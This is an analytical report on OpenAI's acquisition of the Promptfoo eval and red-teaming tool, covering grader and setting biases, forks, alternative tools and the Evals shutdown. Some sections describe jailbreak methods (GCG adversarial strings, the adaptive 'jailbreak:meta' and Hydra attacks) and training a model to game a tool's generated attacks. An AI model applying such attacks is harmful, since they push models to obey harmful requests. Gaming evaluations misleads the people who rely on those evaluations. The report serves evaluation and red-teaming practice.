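Connector settings can change a comparison before any grader sees the answers. By default, Promptfoo limits answers to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for OpenAI models that don't reason before they answer, but sets no limit for OpenAI's reasoning models. GPT-4.1 could therefore fail a test that needs a long report, while GPT-6 Luna passed it, only because Promptfoo cut off GPT-4.1's answer.

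Different limits on GPT and Claude could have the same effect. Promptfoo advises users to set the limit themselves when they compare models. They can also add a "finish-reason" assertion to detect answers cut off by the limit. Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before answering, needs similar attention because a comparison between GPT on high effort and Claude on low effort wouldn't show much about which model is better.

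The pass mark can also affect a comparison. If a grader returns a score but no pass-or-fail verdict, Promptfoo passes any answer that scores above zero unless the user sets a threshold. For example, if Claude answers every part of a question and scores 1, while GPT answers half of it and scores 0.5, both pass. A user can detect this by comparing scores with verdicts, and can prevent it by setting a threshold.

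Many users copy a configuration from the documentation and change only the questions. In one of Promptfoo's introductory examples, GPT-5.4 grades GPT-5 mini. If a user adds Claude to the test, GPT-5.4 will grade both models unless the user also changes the grader. Promptfoo's documentation already used mostly OpenAI models in its examples when GPT-4.1 was current.

Not every example favours OpenAI. The quick start in Promptfoo's *LLM Providers* lists GPT-5 alongside Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which are both newer, so anyone who copied it and published the results would put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The example is more likely to be outdated than deliberately biased, and the same would be true of one that favoured GPT. Users can guard against both outdated and biased examples by checking that the models they compare are current and similar in price.

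### Uneven upkeep of the connectors

A faulty connector can still return answers but lower a model's score. Promptfoo's mid-2025 release notes, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, include several small fixes of this kind. The developers corrected how Promptfoo labelled Gemini's messages in a conversation and removed a length setting from requests to GPT-5. A first-time contributor corrected the price of Claude Haiku 3.5, which matters to anyone comparing models by cost.

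These faults affected OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike, and they occurred before the sale. Ownership could change how quickly the team fixes such faults for each supplier. A delay in supporting a rival's new model would be easier to spot than a fault in an existing connector.

To check for such a fault, a user can send some of the prompts Claude failed directly to Anthropic's service with the same settings. If the answers are consistently better, the connector is probably causing the failures. A team can also build its own connection to Claude with Promptfoo's generic web connector and compare the results. The team should also count technical errors separately from wrong answers.

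### Attacks that suit some models better than others

The choice of attacks can affect a red-team comparison as much as the choice of grader. Promptfoo offers a strategy called GCG, which searches for odd strings of text that make a model obey harmful requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developing attacks on open models and then trying them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 but 2.1% against Claude 2. The researchers suggested that GPT models might be more vulnerable because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

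In that case, the attacks put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage. But if OpenAI trained GPT to resist the attacks that Promptfoo typically generates, GPT would score better in Promptfoo's tests without becoming equally resistant to other attacks. OpenAI might consider this ordinary safety work, since developers train their models against known attacks.

Adaptive attacks can also make models' failure rates harder to compare. Promptfoo's "jailbreak:meta" strategy uses the results of earlier attempts to choose attacks that work against the particular target. It can therefore find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks would miss, but it may use different attacks on GPT and Claude.

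For a fairer comparison, the team would first generate one set of attacks and run it unchanged against each model. Promptfoo allows this because it has separate commands for creating tests and running them. The team would then give an adaptive strategy the same number of attempts against each model and report those results separately.

The team should also try attacks from outside OpenAI. Promptfoo can run published collections such as HarmBench and CyberSecEval, although developers may have trained their models on those too. Attacks that the team writes itself and keeps private are a better check. If GPT does much better than Claude on Promptfoo's generated attacks but not on private ones of the same kind, the generated set may be biased in GPT's favour.

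The number of attacks also matters. By default, Promptfoo generates five tests for each plugin before it applies any strategies. With five attacks on personal data, one extra leak changes the failure rate by 20 percentage points, so a small difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

### No documented bias since the sale

There is no known documented case of Promptfoo's scoring favouring OpenAI's models since the sale. The built-in OpenAI grader changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Sol, which is also an OpenAI model. The change may have increased or reduced self-preference, but no published measurements compare the two graders in Promptfoo.

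The default model for Google users shows how hard it is to interpret small differences. Promptfoo's list of defaults still names Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the program supports much newer Gemini models. The team may be giving Google less attention, or the entry may be outdated, since the same page lists GPT-5 as the default for OpenAI users and newer pages contradict that.

The lack of a documented case is only modestly reassuring, because a small bias would be easy to miss in everyday use. Anyone can test for changes in the public code by running a version from before the sale and a current one on the same saved answers, specifying the same grader and settings for both. If Claude's scores fall in the newer version and GPT's don't, the first places to look for the cause are differences between the two versions' grading prompts and scoring code.

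## Whether users can fork the project or move to another tool

Users who distrust OpenAI can start a fork, an independently maintained continuation of Promptfoo, or move their tests to another tool. Commentators disagree about how well a fork would do. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, predicted that the community would "fork it fast" if Promptfoo began to favour OpenAI's products or closed its code. TinyFish thought copying the code would be easy, but bringing the contributors and large corporate users along would be much harder.

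### What a fork would start with

The MIT licence lets anyone fork the repository, which contains the current code, change history, automated tests and documentation source. Users' existing test files would work with the fork at first, because it would start as the same program.

A fork would need a new name, and so a new listing on npm, the service JavaScript developers use to install packages. Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source projects, recorded 415,776 downloads of Promptfoo from npm in one month in spring 2026. Some companies have scripts that run Promptfoo whenever a developer changes the company's application. If those scripts request the latest version of "promptfoo", they will keep installing OpenAI's version until someone edits them.

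OpenAI also controls the servers that generate many of the red-team attacks. It could refuse to let a fork use them, and the fork's developers would then have to build their own service or do without the plugins that work only remotely. Any fork would also need people to replace Promptfoo's paid maintainers.

How much work a fork takes depends on the licence for later versions. As long as OpenAI keeps publishing under the MIT licence, a fork's maintainers can copy each new version and change only what their users object to, such as the default grader. A few volunteers could probably manage that. If OpenAI closed later versions, the maintainers would have to write every new connector and security fix themselves. Two well-known forks, OpenTofu and Valkey, started in that position.

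### Terraform and OpenTofu

Companies use Terraform to set up servers and other cloud services from text files. Its owner, HashiCorp, announced on 10 August 2023 that it would switch its products from an open-source licence to the Business Source License, which restricted competitors' use of the code. About six weeks later, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, adopted a fork of Terraform called OpenTofu, according to TechTarget's *Linux Foundation ups ante on HashiCorp, hosts Terraform fork*.

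The fork's backers included firms such as Spacelift and env0, which sold services built around Terraform and whose business was threatened by the new licence. Spacelift reported that more than ten engineers from several companies began by renaming the program throughout its code and getting its automated tests to work again. The Linux Foundation announced that over 140 organisations had pledged support, including at least 18 full-time developers for five years.

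Many of those developers don't seem to have appeared. Six months after the fork, a blogger found only about five people actively contributing to OpenTofu's main repository, compared with about nine for Terraform (*Current OpenTofu contributors vs. pledged FTEs*, from LeanerCloud News). The count came from GitHub's activity graphs, which can miss people who review code or answer users' questions.

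OpenTofu survived anyway, and in April 2025 it joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, at the entry level for young projects, according to Masiero's *Terraform competitor OpenTofu joins the CNCF in sandbox status*. By about then, developers had downloaded it from GitHub nearly 10 million times, according to Cloud Native Now's *OpenTofu Project Adds OCI Registry to Share and Reuse Components*. OpenTofu (2026) announced a test version of release 1.12 in April 2026. The financial firm Fidelity Investments, which manages more than 2,000 applications with Terraform and OpenTofu, has described moving to OpenTofu in stages, according to TurboGeek's *OpenTofu vs Terraform in 2026*.

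A handful of paid engineers may therefore be enough to maintain a fork, but OpenTofu had help that a Promptfoo fork would lack. Terraform's connectors to cloud services are separate projects, and LeanerCloud News notes that the cloud companies largely maintain them. Promptfoo keeps its 60 or so connectors in its own repository, so a fork's developers would have to maintain them as well as the main program.

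### Redis and Valkey

Redis changed its licence on 20 March 2024. Eight days later, a group of companies launched Valkey, a fork of the last open-source version, as a Linux Foundation project. In its first six months, 29 people from ten companies worked on it, and 18 of them had contributed to Redis, according to *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024). Amazon, which sells a hosted version of Redis, supplied the most contributors.

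Valkey started quickly because engineers outside Redis already knew the code and their employers publicly backed the fork. Competition from Valkey may have influenced Redis's decision to offer its software under an open-source licence again in May 2025.

A single large company can also maintain a fork, as Amazon did after creating OpenSearch from the search engine Elasticsearch in 2021. In all of these cases, companies that made money from the original program had an immediate reason to fund its replacement.

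### Who writes Promptfoo's code

TinyFish's figure of 248 contributors is a poor guide to who could maintain a Promptfoo fork. Promptfoo's *Securing the Future of AI* claims more than 323 contributors, and the Linux Foundation's *LLM Prompt Testing Tools* lists 1,113 from 221 organisations without explaining how it counted them. None of these totals shows how much each person did.

Ecosyste.ms listed 8,907 commits by 298 contributors as of 9 June 2026. Bots made 1,544 of them, mostly routine updates to other software that Promptfoo uses. Of the remaining 7,363, Webster made 2,904 and D'Angelo 2,578, or 74% between them. Three colleagues with Promptfoo email addresses bring the staff's share to 80%. Another three frequent contributors probably worked there too, which would raise the share to 88%.

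About three-quarters of the 298 contributors made only one or two commits. Commits are a rough measure, since one can be anything from a spelling correction to a whole new connector, but the gap in commit counts is too large to be explained by this. The people who know Promptfoo best worked for the company that OpenAI bought. The founders' share of commits was somewhat lower in the year to June 2026, at 64%.

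Outsiders could still help maintain a fork. A few commits to Promptfoo came from email addresses at companies that host models, including Fireworks AI and Atlas Cloud, probably to support their own services. These companies might maintain their own connectors in a fork too. AI coding agents could make routine repairs; one called Gru has made 105 commits to Promptfoo. But people would still have to choose fair defaults, check security fixes and persuade companies to trust the fork.

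### Who would pay for a fork

Anthropic and Google have the most obvious motive to maintain a fork, and they can afford to. Five engineers at an assumed $400,000 each would cost $2 million a year. But contributors using Anthropic email addresses have made only two commits to Promptfoo, and those using Google addresses three, all before June 2025. Staff at both companies may also have contributed from private accounts. Either company could write its own tests more easily than run a public project, and a fork controlled by Anthropic would have the same conflict of interest as OpenAI's version.

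Large businesses that use Promptfoo could jointly fund a fork, but each would gain little. A bank could solve its own problem by spending a few weeks moving its tests to another tool, whereas funding a fork would mean paying for years of work that also benefits every other bank. Security firms that sell services based on Promptfoo would have a stronger reason to pay, much as Spacelift did, but none has announced a fork.

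No actively maintained fork of Promptfoo is known to exist. GitHub listed 1,947 forks in June 2026, but it counts any copy made on the site as a fork, including those that developers make to suggest a single fix. One such copy had no stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and still displayed Promptfoo's front page. Someone republished a version on npm under a slightly different name in November 2025, before the sale, but that listing is no longer available.

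This doesn't show that a fork would fail. OpenAI has kept the licence, so nobody has yet had the reason to fork that HashiCorp and Redis gave their competitors when they changed theirs. AI Productivity's prediction is plausible if OpenAI closes the code and a few companies depend on it commercially. If Promptfoo instead became slightly worse at testing Claude each month, no single change would force those companies to act, and most users would probably switch to another tool.

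### Moving tests to another tool

Langfuse, an open-source platform for recording and evaluating what AI applications do, has published a guide to moving from Promptfoo. As a competitor, Langfuse has a reason to make the move look easy, but it says openly in the guide what users lose by switching.

| Part of a Promptfoo setup | What happens to it in Langfuse |
|---|---|
| Test questions and expected values | A script imports them |
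| Prompts | They work unchanged |
| Model names and settings | The team stores them with the prompts |
| Fixed-code assertions | The team rewrites them as short functions |
| Assertions that need a grader | The team writes a grading function or picks a ready-made one |
| Automatic grid of models and prompts | The team writes a loop that runs the tests once for each model or prompt |
| Weights and pass marks for single assertions | No direct equivalent |
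| Past results | They stay in Promptfoo's files |
| Red-team scans | No equivalent |

Moving the riddle eval to Langfuse would take an afternoon. The two riddles and their expected words would become entries in a Langfuse dataset, and the "icontains" rule would become a function of a few lines that checks both riddles. A suite with 500 tests but only two kinds of assertion would need little more new code than the riddle eval. A suite with 20 kinds, each with its own weight, would take much longer to move, and its maintainers would need to write Python or TypeScript instead of editing a settings file.

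The new scores may not be comparable with the old ones, because a rebuilt grader can score the same answer differently. Langfuse advises teams to run a new baseline after the move and test the grader on answers they already know to be good or bad. Teams should also check which model does the grading, because the guide's sample code uses GPT-4.1. Anyone who copied that code to get away from OpenAI would still have an OpenAI model grading Claude's answers.

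Red teaming is the main obstacle to leaving Promptfoo. Langfuse advises readers to keep Promptfoo for it and says teams commonly do. Those teams would still rely on OpenAI's tool for security tests, and would need a second tool alongside Langfuse to leave completely.

### The alternatives and their owners

Six tools cover much of what Promptfoo does, though none replaces all of it.

| Tool | Owner | Licence | Main use |
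|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | MIT | Evals of models and agents, written in Python |
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | Scanning models for security weaknesses |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | Building red-team attacks, including long conversations |
| DeepEval | Confident AI | Apache 2.0 | Evals in Python, with some red teaming |
| Langfuse | ClickHouse, a database company | MIT for the core | Evals and monitoring of live applications |
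| Braintrust | Braintrust, a private company | Proprietary | Hosted evals and monitoring |

A team could replace Promptfoo's evals with DeepEval or Inspect and its scans with garak or PyRIT. Like Promptfoo, garak is free, runs from the command line, and tests for prompt injection, data leaks and other failures, according to Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier*. But garak wouldn't read a Promptfoo configuration, so the team would have to set up its scans again, and the new scans would use a different set of attacks.

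Competitors write many of the published comparisons, which is a reason to read them with caution. Braintrust's *Best Promptfoo alternatives in 2026* (2026) ranks Braintrust's own product first. It appeared six days before OpenAI announced the purchase, so its objections concern shared dashboards and the monitoring of live applications rather than ownership. Braintrust also writes that Promptfoo has no built-in way to measure whether an application found the right documents and kept to them, but Langfuse lists assertions for this among Promptfoo's features. Braintrust is more convincing when it argues against its own interest, as in its recommendation of Promptfoo to teams that need only red teaming.

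Hosted alternatives can also create a privacy problem that a local eval doesn't have. Braintrust normally stores results on its own servers, and customers need its most expensive plan to host the platform themselves. Teams can self-host Langfuse for free, but they then have to run the platform.

### Whether every owner has a conflict

Defenders of the sale can correctly reply that every tool has an owner with interests. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which own two of the obvious replacements for Promptfoo's red teaming, are poor examples of neutrality. Microsoft, the owner of PyRIT, sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service and held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. NVIDIA publishes its own models and sells chips to most of the large model developers.

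The other owners' interests are less of a problem for someone comparing GPT with Claude. Confident AI might keep useful features out of the free DeepEval to sell its paid platform, but it has no model that would gain from a biased score. The same is true of ClickHouse and Braintrust. The British government wants AI companies to invest in the country and has partnership agreements with several of them, so it might be reluctant to embarrass them. But that gives it no obvious reason to prefer OpenAI's models to Anthropic's.

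AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, reports that some teams now want red-teaming tools that no model provider owns. A tool's owner can change, however. Sacra suggested Protect AI and SPLX as neutral alternatives, but larger security companies had already bought both: Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Zscaler bought SPLX. Neither buyer competes with OpenAI or Anthropic to sell general-purpose models, so customers comparing those models have less reason to doubt these tools' neutrality than Promptfoo's.

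To avoid relying entirely on one owner, a team could keep Promptfoo and also run its most important tests in Inspect, using the same questions, model settings and grader. If Claude did much worse in only one of the tools, the team would know to check that tool for a fault before choosing a model.

### Foundation ownership

OpenAI could also hand Promptfoo to a foundation. In December 2025, three months before it announced the purchase, OpenAI set up the Agentic AI Foundation with Anthropic and the payments company Block. The foundation hosts open-source projects and operates under the Linux Foundation. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, and Block contributed an agent called goose.

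The foundation's members pay for its work, and its governing board sets the budget and decides which projects to admit. Each project's maintainers make the technical decisions. If Promptfoo joined on similar terms, OpenAI couldn't change the default grader or the licence of the official version on its own.

AGENTS.md was easy to give away because it is a simple text format that becomes more useful as rivals adopt it, whereas Promptfoo is a working product. OpenAI could give up the open-source library and still use its code in Frontier, but it would lose control over how the library develops.

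A foundation also doesn't guarantee balanced control. env0 reported that the first five seats on OpenTofu's steering committee went to env0, Gruntwork, Harness, Spacelift and Scalr, all companies with a commercial interest in the project. If OpenAI still employed nearly everyone who understood Promptfoo's code, it would have great influence whatever the foundation's rules were. It would also control the servers that generate attacks unless it transferred them or the foundation paid for its own.

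Users can't make OpenAI hand over Promptfoo, but they could fork it and take the fork to the Linux Foundation without OpenAI's consent. OpenTofu's backers did this with Terraform when HashiCorp didn't hand it over. Promptfoo's users would first need engineers to maintain their fork.

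## What has happened to Promptfoo since, and to other tools bought by model developers

OpenAI has so far kept the promises that outsiders can check. Promptfoo was still under the MIT licence three months after the sale, and by November 2026 it supported Anthropic's newest Claude models. But most of the dated evidence about Promptfoo's development ends in June 2026. That month, OpenAI announced it was closing its own evaluation product and began sending that product's users to Promptfoo.

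### Licence, releases and contributions

In June 2026, ecosyste.ms listed Promptfoo's code repository and npm package under the MIT licence. Nobody has reported a change since, and one would be hard to hide because anyone can read the licence file on GitHub.

The newest release in that listing was version 0.121.13, from 28 May 2026. Version numbers give a rough idea of how often the team published. Promptfoo released version 0.119.12 on 24 November (Promptfoo, 2025) and had reached version 0.120.12 by 12 January (Promptfoo, 2026). If the team skipped no numbers, it published at least 13 versions in those seven weeks, or one about every four days. From then until 28 May it published at least 15 more, or one about every nine days. The pace may not have slowed, because there could have been many more 0.120 releases before 0.121 began.

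Commits are a better measure. The repository had 8,187 in mid-April and 8,907 on 9 June, an increase of roughly 90 a week, compared with an average of 82 a week over the year to June. The two totals come from different services, which may count slightly differently, and bots make some of the commits. Still, work on the free tool clearly didn't collapse after the team joined OpenAI.

Promptfoo published a summary of new features for every month from July 2025 to January 2026, but as of April 2026 it had not published one for any later month. The February summary would have been due around the time of the sale, so the team may simply have been busy.

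It's harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept accepting code from outsiders. According to ecosyste.ms, 54 accounts submitted 984 pull requests (proposed code changes) in the year to June 2026, and the team merged 567 of them. Requests took an average of two days to close. But only the last three months of that year came after the sale, and the figures include requests from staff and 177 from bots.

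The count is also incomplete. GitHub numbers pull requests and reported problems in one sequence, and the numbers in Promptfoo's release notes rose by about 700 between the November and January versions alone. These figures can't show whether OpenAI has changed how it treats outside contributors. They include ten pull requests from the account "mldangelo-oai". This looks like D'Angelo's work account at OpenAI, which would mean at least one founder was still writing code for the free tool.

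The promise to support existing customers is the hardest to check, because their contracts are private. Promptfoo still offers its on-premises version, and no customer has publicly complained of losing support. But large companies seldom discuss their suppliers in public, so a few unhappy customers could go unnoticed.

### Support for rivals' new models

If OpenAI were neglecting its rivals, users might first see it in how long they had to wait for new Claude and Gemini models. This table compares the date each model came out with the earliest evidence that Promptfoo supported it:

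| Model | Released | Supported in Promptfoo | Longest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | During November 2025 | 18 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | During November 2025 | 12 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | During December 2025 | 20 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | During December 2025 | 14 days |
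| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25–29 May 2026 | By 21 November 2026 | About 180 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | About 9 June 2026 | By 21 November 2026 | About 165 days |

The first five models came out before the sale, when Promptfoo supported new models from all three companies within three weeks. The release dates of the two later models come from Anthropic's *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026) and from an article on Fable 5 by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Promptfoo's *Anthropic*, the guide to the Claude connector, lists the models that work but not when the team added them. Promptfoo may have supported Opus 4.8 on the day it was released or not until autumn.

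Seven models would be too few to establish a trend even with exact dates. Both models from after the sale are Claude models, so they can't show whether OpenAI's own models now get support sooner. Promptfoo's documentation also covers GPT-6.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but again without the dates support began. A user who wants a proper comparison could get the dates from the commit history.

The guide is better evidence that the Claude connector hasn't been abandoned. In November 2026 it listed 18 Claude models, 12 of them Opus 4.8 or newer. It also covers a version of Anthropic's web-fetching tool dated 18 March 2026, two days after D'Angelo announced that Promptfoo had joined OpenAI, so the team must have added it after the sale. Other details would take an engineer some time to get right, such as how the connector resumes Claude up to five times if it stops partway through a long task and adds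 up the cost of each part.

But one default setting puts Claude at a disadvantage. Promptfoo sets no length limit for OpenAI's reasoning models but limits Claude to 1,024 tokens, or 2,048 if it thinks before it answers. The thinking counts towards the limit. Suppose a team asks Claude and an OpenAI reasoning model for a 1,200-word report, which takes about 1,600 tokens. If Claude uses 800 tokens for thinking, Promptfoo cuts off its report, while the OpenAI model finishes.

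OpenAI's ownership probably isn't the cause of this. Anthropic's service requires a limit with every request and OpenAI's doesn't, so the developers had to choose one for Claude, though a neutral maintainer could still choose a higher one.

### The closure of OpenAI Evals

OpenAI Evals was a hosted service, so developers stored and ran their tests on OpenAI's platform. In the example in OpenAI's documentation, a model sorts IT help desk requests into "Hardware", "Software" and "Other". The developer uploads a file of correctly labelled requests, and a grader checks whether the model's answer matches each label exactly.

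On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the service and recommended Promptfoo instead. Existing users would have 150 days to move their evals before they became read-only on 31 October, and another 30 days to copy any that remained before the planned shutdown on 30 November.

Gonzales (2026) reports in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* that the closure covers the dashboard, the API for starting tests, and the graders. He warned that a test that never runs can be harder to notice than one that fails. Many companies run evals automatically before releasing a new version of an application. If the release script treats a missing result as a pass, a faulty version could reach customers without warning.

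OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains that Evals users could test models from Google and Anthropic, and models hosted by Together and Fireworks, as well as OpenAI's own. OpenAI paid for these external runs, up to a monthly limit that rose from $5 to $200 with the customer's usage tier. Users could also connect a model they hosted themselves. But external models couldn't use tools in these tests, so Evals was little help in comparing agents.

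A team that compared Claude with GPT in Evals was therefore already relying on OpenAI's test, which ran on OpenAI's servers. With Promptfoo, the team has to pay Anthropic for Claude's answers, but it can test agents properly and keep the tests in its own files.

#### Moving the tests

OpenAI's migration guide described a button for exporting an eval as a ready-to-run Promptfoo configuration. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's developer forum, cboisen asked where to find it. The export menu that cboisen found produced only a JSONL file, a plain text file with one record per line.

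One person replied by repeating the guide's steps, then pointed to the same menu and advised cboisen to check that Promptfoo was installed, which had nothing to do with the problem. Another, who signed as Mark G., explained that there were two kinds of export. A Promptfoo configuration contains the prompts, models, test cases and assertions needed to run an eval again. The JSONL file holds only the results of a finished run, so nobody can rebuild the eval from it. He added that some types of eval couldn't be exported as a configuration. It is unclear whether cboisen found the button.

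In its current guide, OpenAI no longer relies on an export and instead tells users to recreate each eval by hand. This is quick for the help-desk example, which needs only the prompt, a list of models and an exact-match rule for each request. A company with 40 evals and its own grading prompts would have far more to do. OpenAI warns that similarity scores may differ in Promptfoo and that agents and tools may need extra setup. It also offers a Promptfoo plugin for Codex, its coding tool, to help write the tests.

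#### More reason to maintain it, and more users who depend on it

The closure gives OpenAI a stronger reason to keep Promptfoo working. OpenAI no longer has its own general evaluation service to offer these customers, and if Promptfoo broke, they would blame OpenAI for sending them there. Some of them used Evals to compare GPT with Claude or Gemini, so OpenAI also has a modest reason to maintain Promptfoo's connectors to rivals' models.

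Until 2026, a team could use OpenAI's own service and check a surprising result in Promptfoo, which an independent company ran. OpenAI then bought Promptfoo and, three months later, announced the end of its own service. As a result, more developers rely on a single tool that OpenAI controls, and a team that wants to check a result independently of OpenAI needs a different tool.

The change is still probably an improvement for most Evals users. OpenAI could end their access to Evals by switching off a server, and gave them six months' notice that it would, but it can't do that to a copy of Promptfoo on their own machines. They don't have to follow OpenAI's recommendation, and since they must rebuild their tests by hand anyway, moving to Inspect or Langfuse may take little more work. The closure also shows that OpenAI will end an evaluation product it no longer wants, even if paying customers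 use it.

### OpenAI Red Teaming

OpenAI sells a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming, to large customers alongside the free version of Promptfoo. OpenAI says the service can support "broader coordination, review, and reporting needs" than a program that one person runs locally.

Customers of the service may submit only code and other assets that they own or have express permission to test. They need OpenAI's written consent before they use it to look for weaknesses in open-source or third-party code. The free version, under the MIT licence, has no such restrictions, so a security researcher could use it to test someone else's open-source agent, although computer-misuse laws would still apply.

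OpenAI hasn't listed which features are only in the paid service, so users can't yet tell whether it is withholding new attacks from the free tool. It also doesn't explain in its documentation how much of the service is built on Promptfoo's code, though its plan to build that code into Frontier suggests that the service and Promptfoo share a good deal of code.

Promptfoo already reserved some features for paying customers before the sale. In 2025 these included audit logs, links to a company's staff account system, and a way to regrade old scans under new rules. Most of them help large organisations manage tests. The team announced its new attack strategies, such as "jailbreak:meta" in October 2025 and Hydra a month later, outside the enterprise section of its release notes. Hydra adapts to the target's replies over several turns of conversation.

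If OpenAI keeps to this division, users of the free version will miss some conveniences but will still get the new attacks. It would be much worse for them if the next strategy like Hydra appeared only in OpenAI Red Teaming or Frontier. No such case is known, but users could check whether the attacks OpenAI advertises to large customers also appear in the public repository.

### Four other purchases

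Promptfoo was one of several companies that OpenAI bought in quick succession. Ashley mentions the health-technology startup Torch, which OpenAI bought in January 2026, and the maker of Sky, an AI interface for Mac computers. The closest comparisons are tools that other developers already used when a model developer bought them.

| Tool | Buyer and announcement | What users were told | What followed |
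|---|---|---|---|
| Rockset, a hosted database | OpenAI, June 2024 | Customers would have to move elsewhere | The service ended for customers by 30 September 2024 |
| neptune.ai, a hosted service for tracking the training of AI models | OpenAI, December 2025 | The service would close after a transition period | Neptune set the closure for early March 2026 |
| Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code | Anthropic, December 2025 | Bun would stay open source under the MIT licence, with the same team | The team kept publishing new versions under that licence |
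| Astral's Python tools, including uv | OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI would keep supporting the open-source tools | No known change of licence |

The two hosted services, Rockset and Neptune, closed to outside customers, while the two sets of open-source tools carried on. When a company wants a hosted service only for its own use, serving outside customers costs it money, and it can end that expense by closing their accounts. Rockset's customers had a little over three months to move their data to another database, and Neptune's had about the same. Neptune had published the code of the program that sent data to its service, but it was of little use once there was no server to receive the data.

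Closing an open-source program would gain the buyer much less, because users would keep their copies and someone could start a fork. Anthropic also depends on Bun, because its coding tool, Claude Code, runs on it. In his post on Astral, Willison interpreted the Bun purchase mainly as a way to ensure the maintenance of a program Anthropic couldn't do without. OpenAI has a similar reason to maintain Promptfoo if Frontier uses the same code, but a weaker one if its engineers build a separate version for Frontier.

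None of the four buyouts is known to have involved a broken promise. Rockset and Neptune told customers at the outset that their services would end, and Bun's users were told then that their tool would continue. This makes OpenAI's statements about Promptfoo somewhat more credible, because OpenAI could have announced a closure in March 2026, as it did when it bought Neptune three months earlier.

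The comparison is still a weak guide to the long term. Anthropic had owned Bun for only about a year by December 2026, and OpenAI announced its purchase of Astral ten days after that of Promptfoo, so Astral's record under OpenAI is no longer than Promptfoo's. Companies that relicense often do so much later. Redis, for example, promised for years to keep its old licence, then dropped it in 2024.

Promptfoo includes both kinds of product. The library resembles Bun and uv, and will probably stay available under the MIT licence for at least the next year or two. Promptfoo Cloud, the enterprise platform and the servers that write and grade red-team attacks are more like Rockset and Neptune. OpenAI promised to keep supporting existing Promptfoo customers, a promise that Rockset's and Neptune's customers did not get. But it now sells OpenAI Red Teaming to the same kind of company, and it may not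 want to maintain two similar products indefinitely. If it merges them, the Evals closure suggests that customers would get several months' notice and have to do much of the migration themselves.

Astral also had a hosted product, pyx, a private package registry for businesses. Willison noticed that neither company mentioned pyx when announcing the sale, although both made promises about the open-source tools. Promptfoo's free users are in a similar position with remote generation. OpenAI promised to keep the code open, but neither it nor the founders promised to keep running the servers for people who don't pay.

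The purchases of Bun and uv don't help predict whether OpenAI will treat its rivals' models fairly in Promptfoo. Bun runs JavaScript and uv installs Python packages, so neither gives its owner a way to make GPT score higher than Claude.
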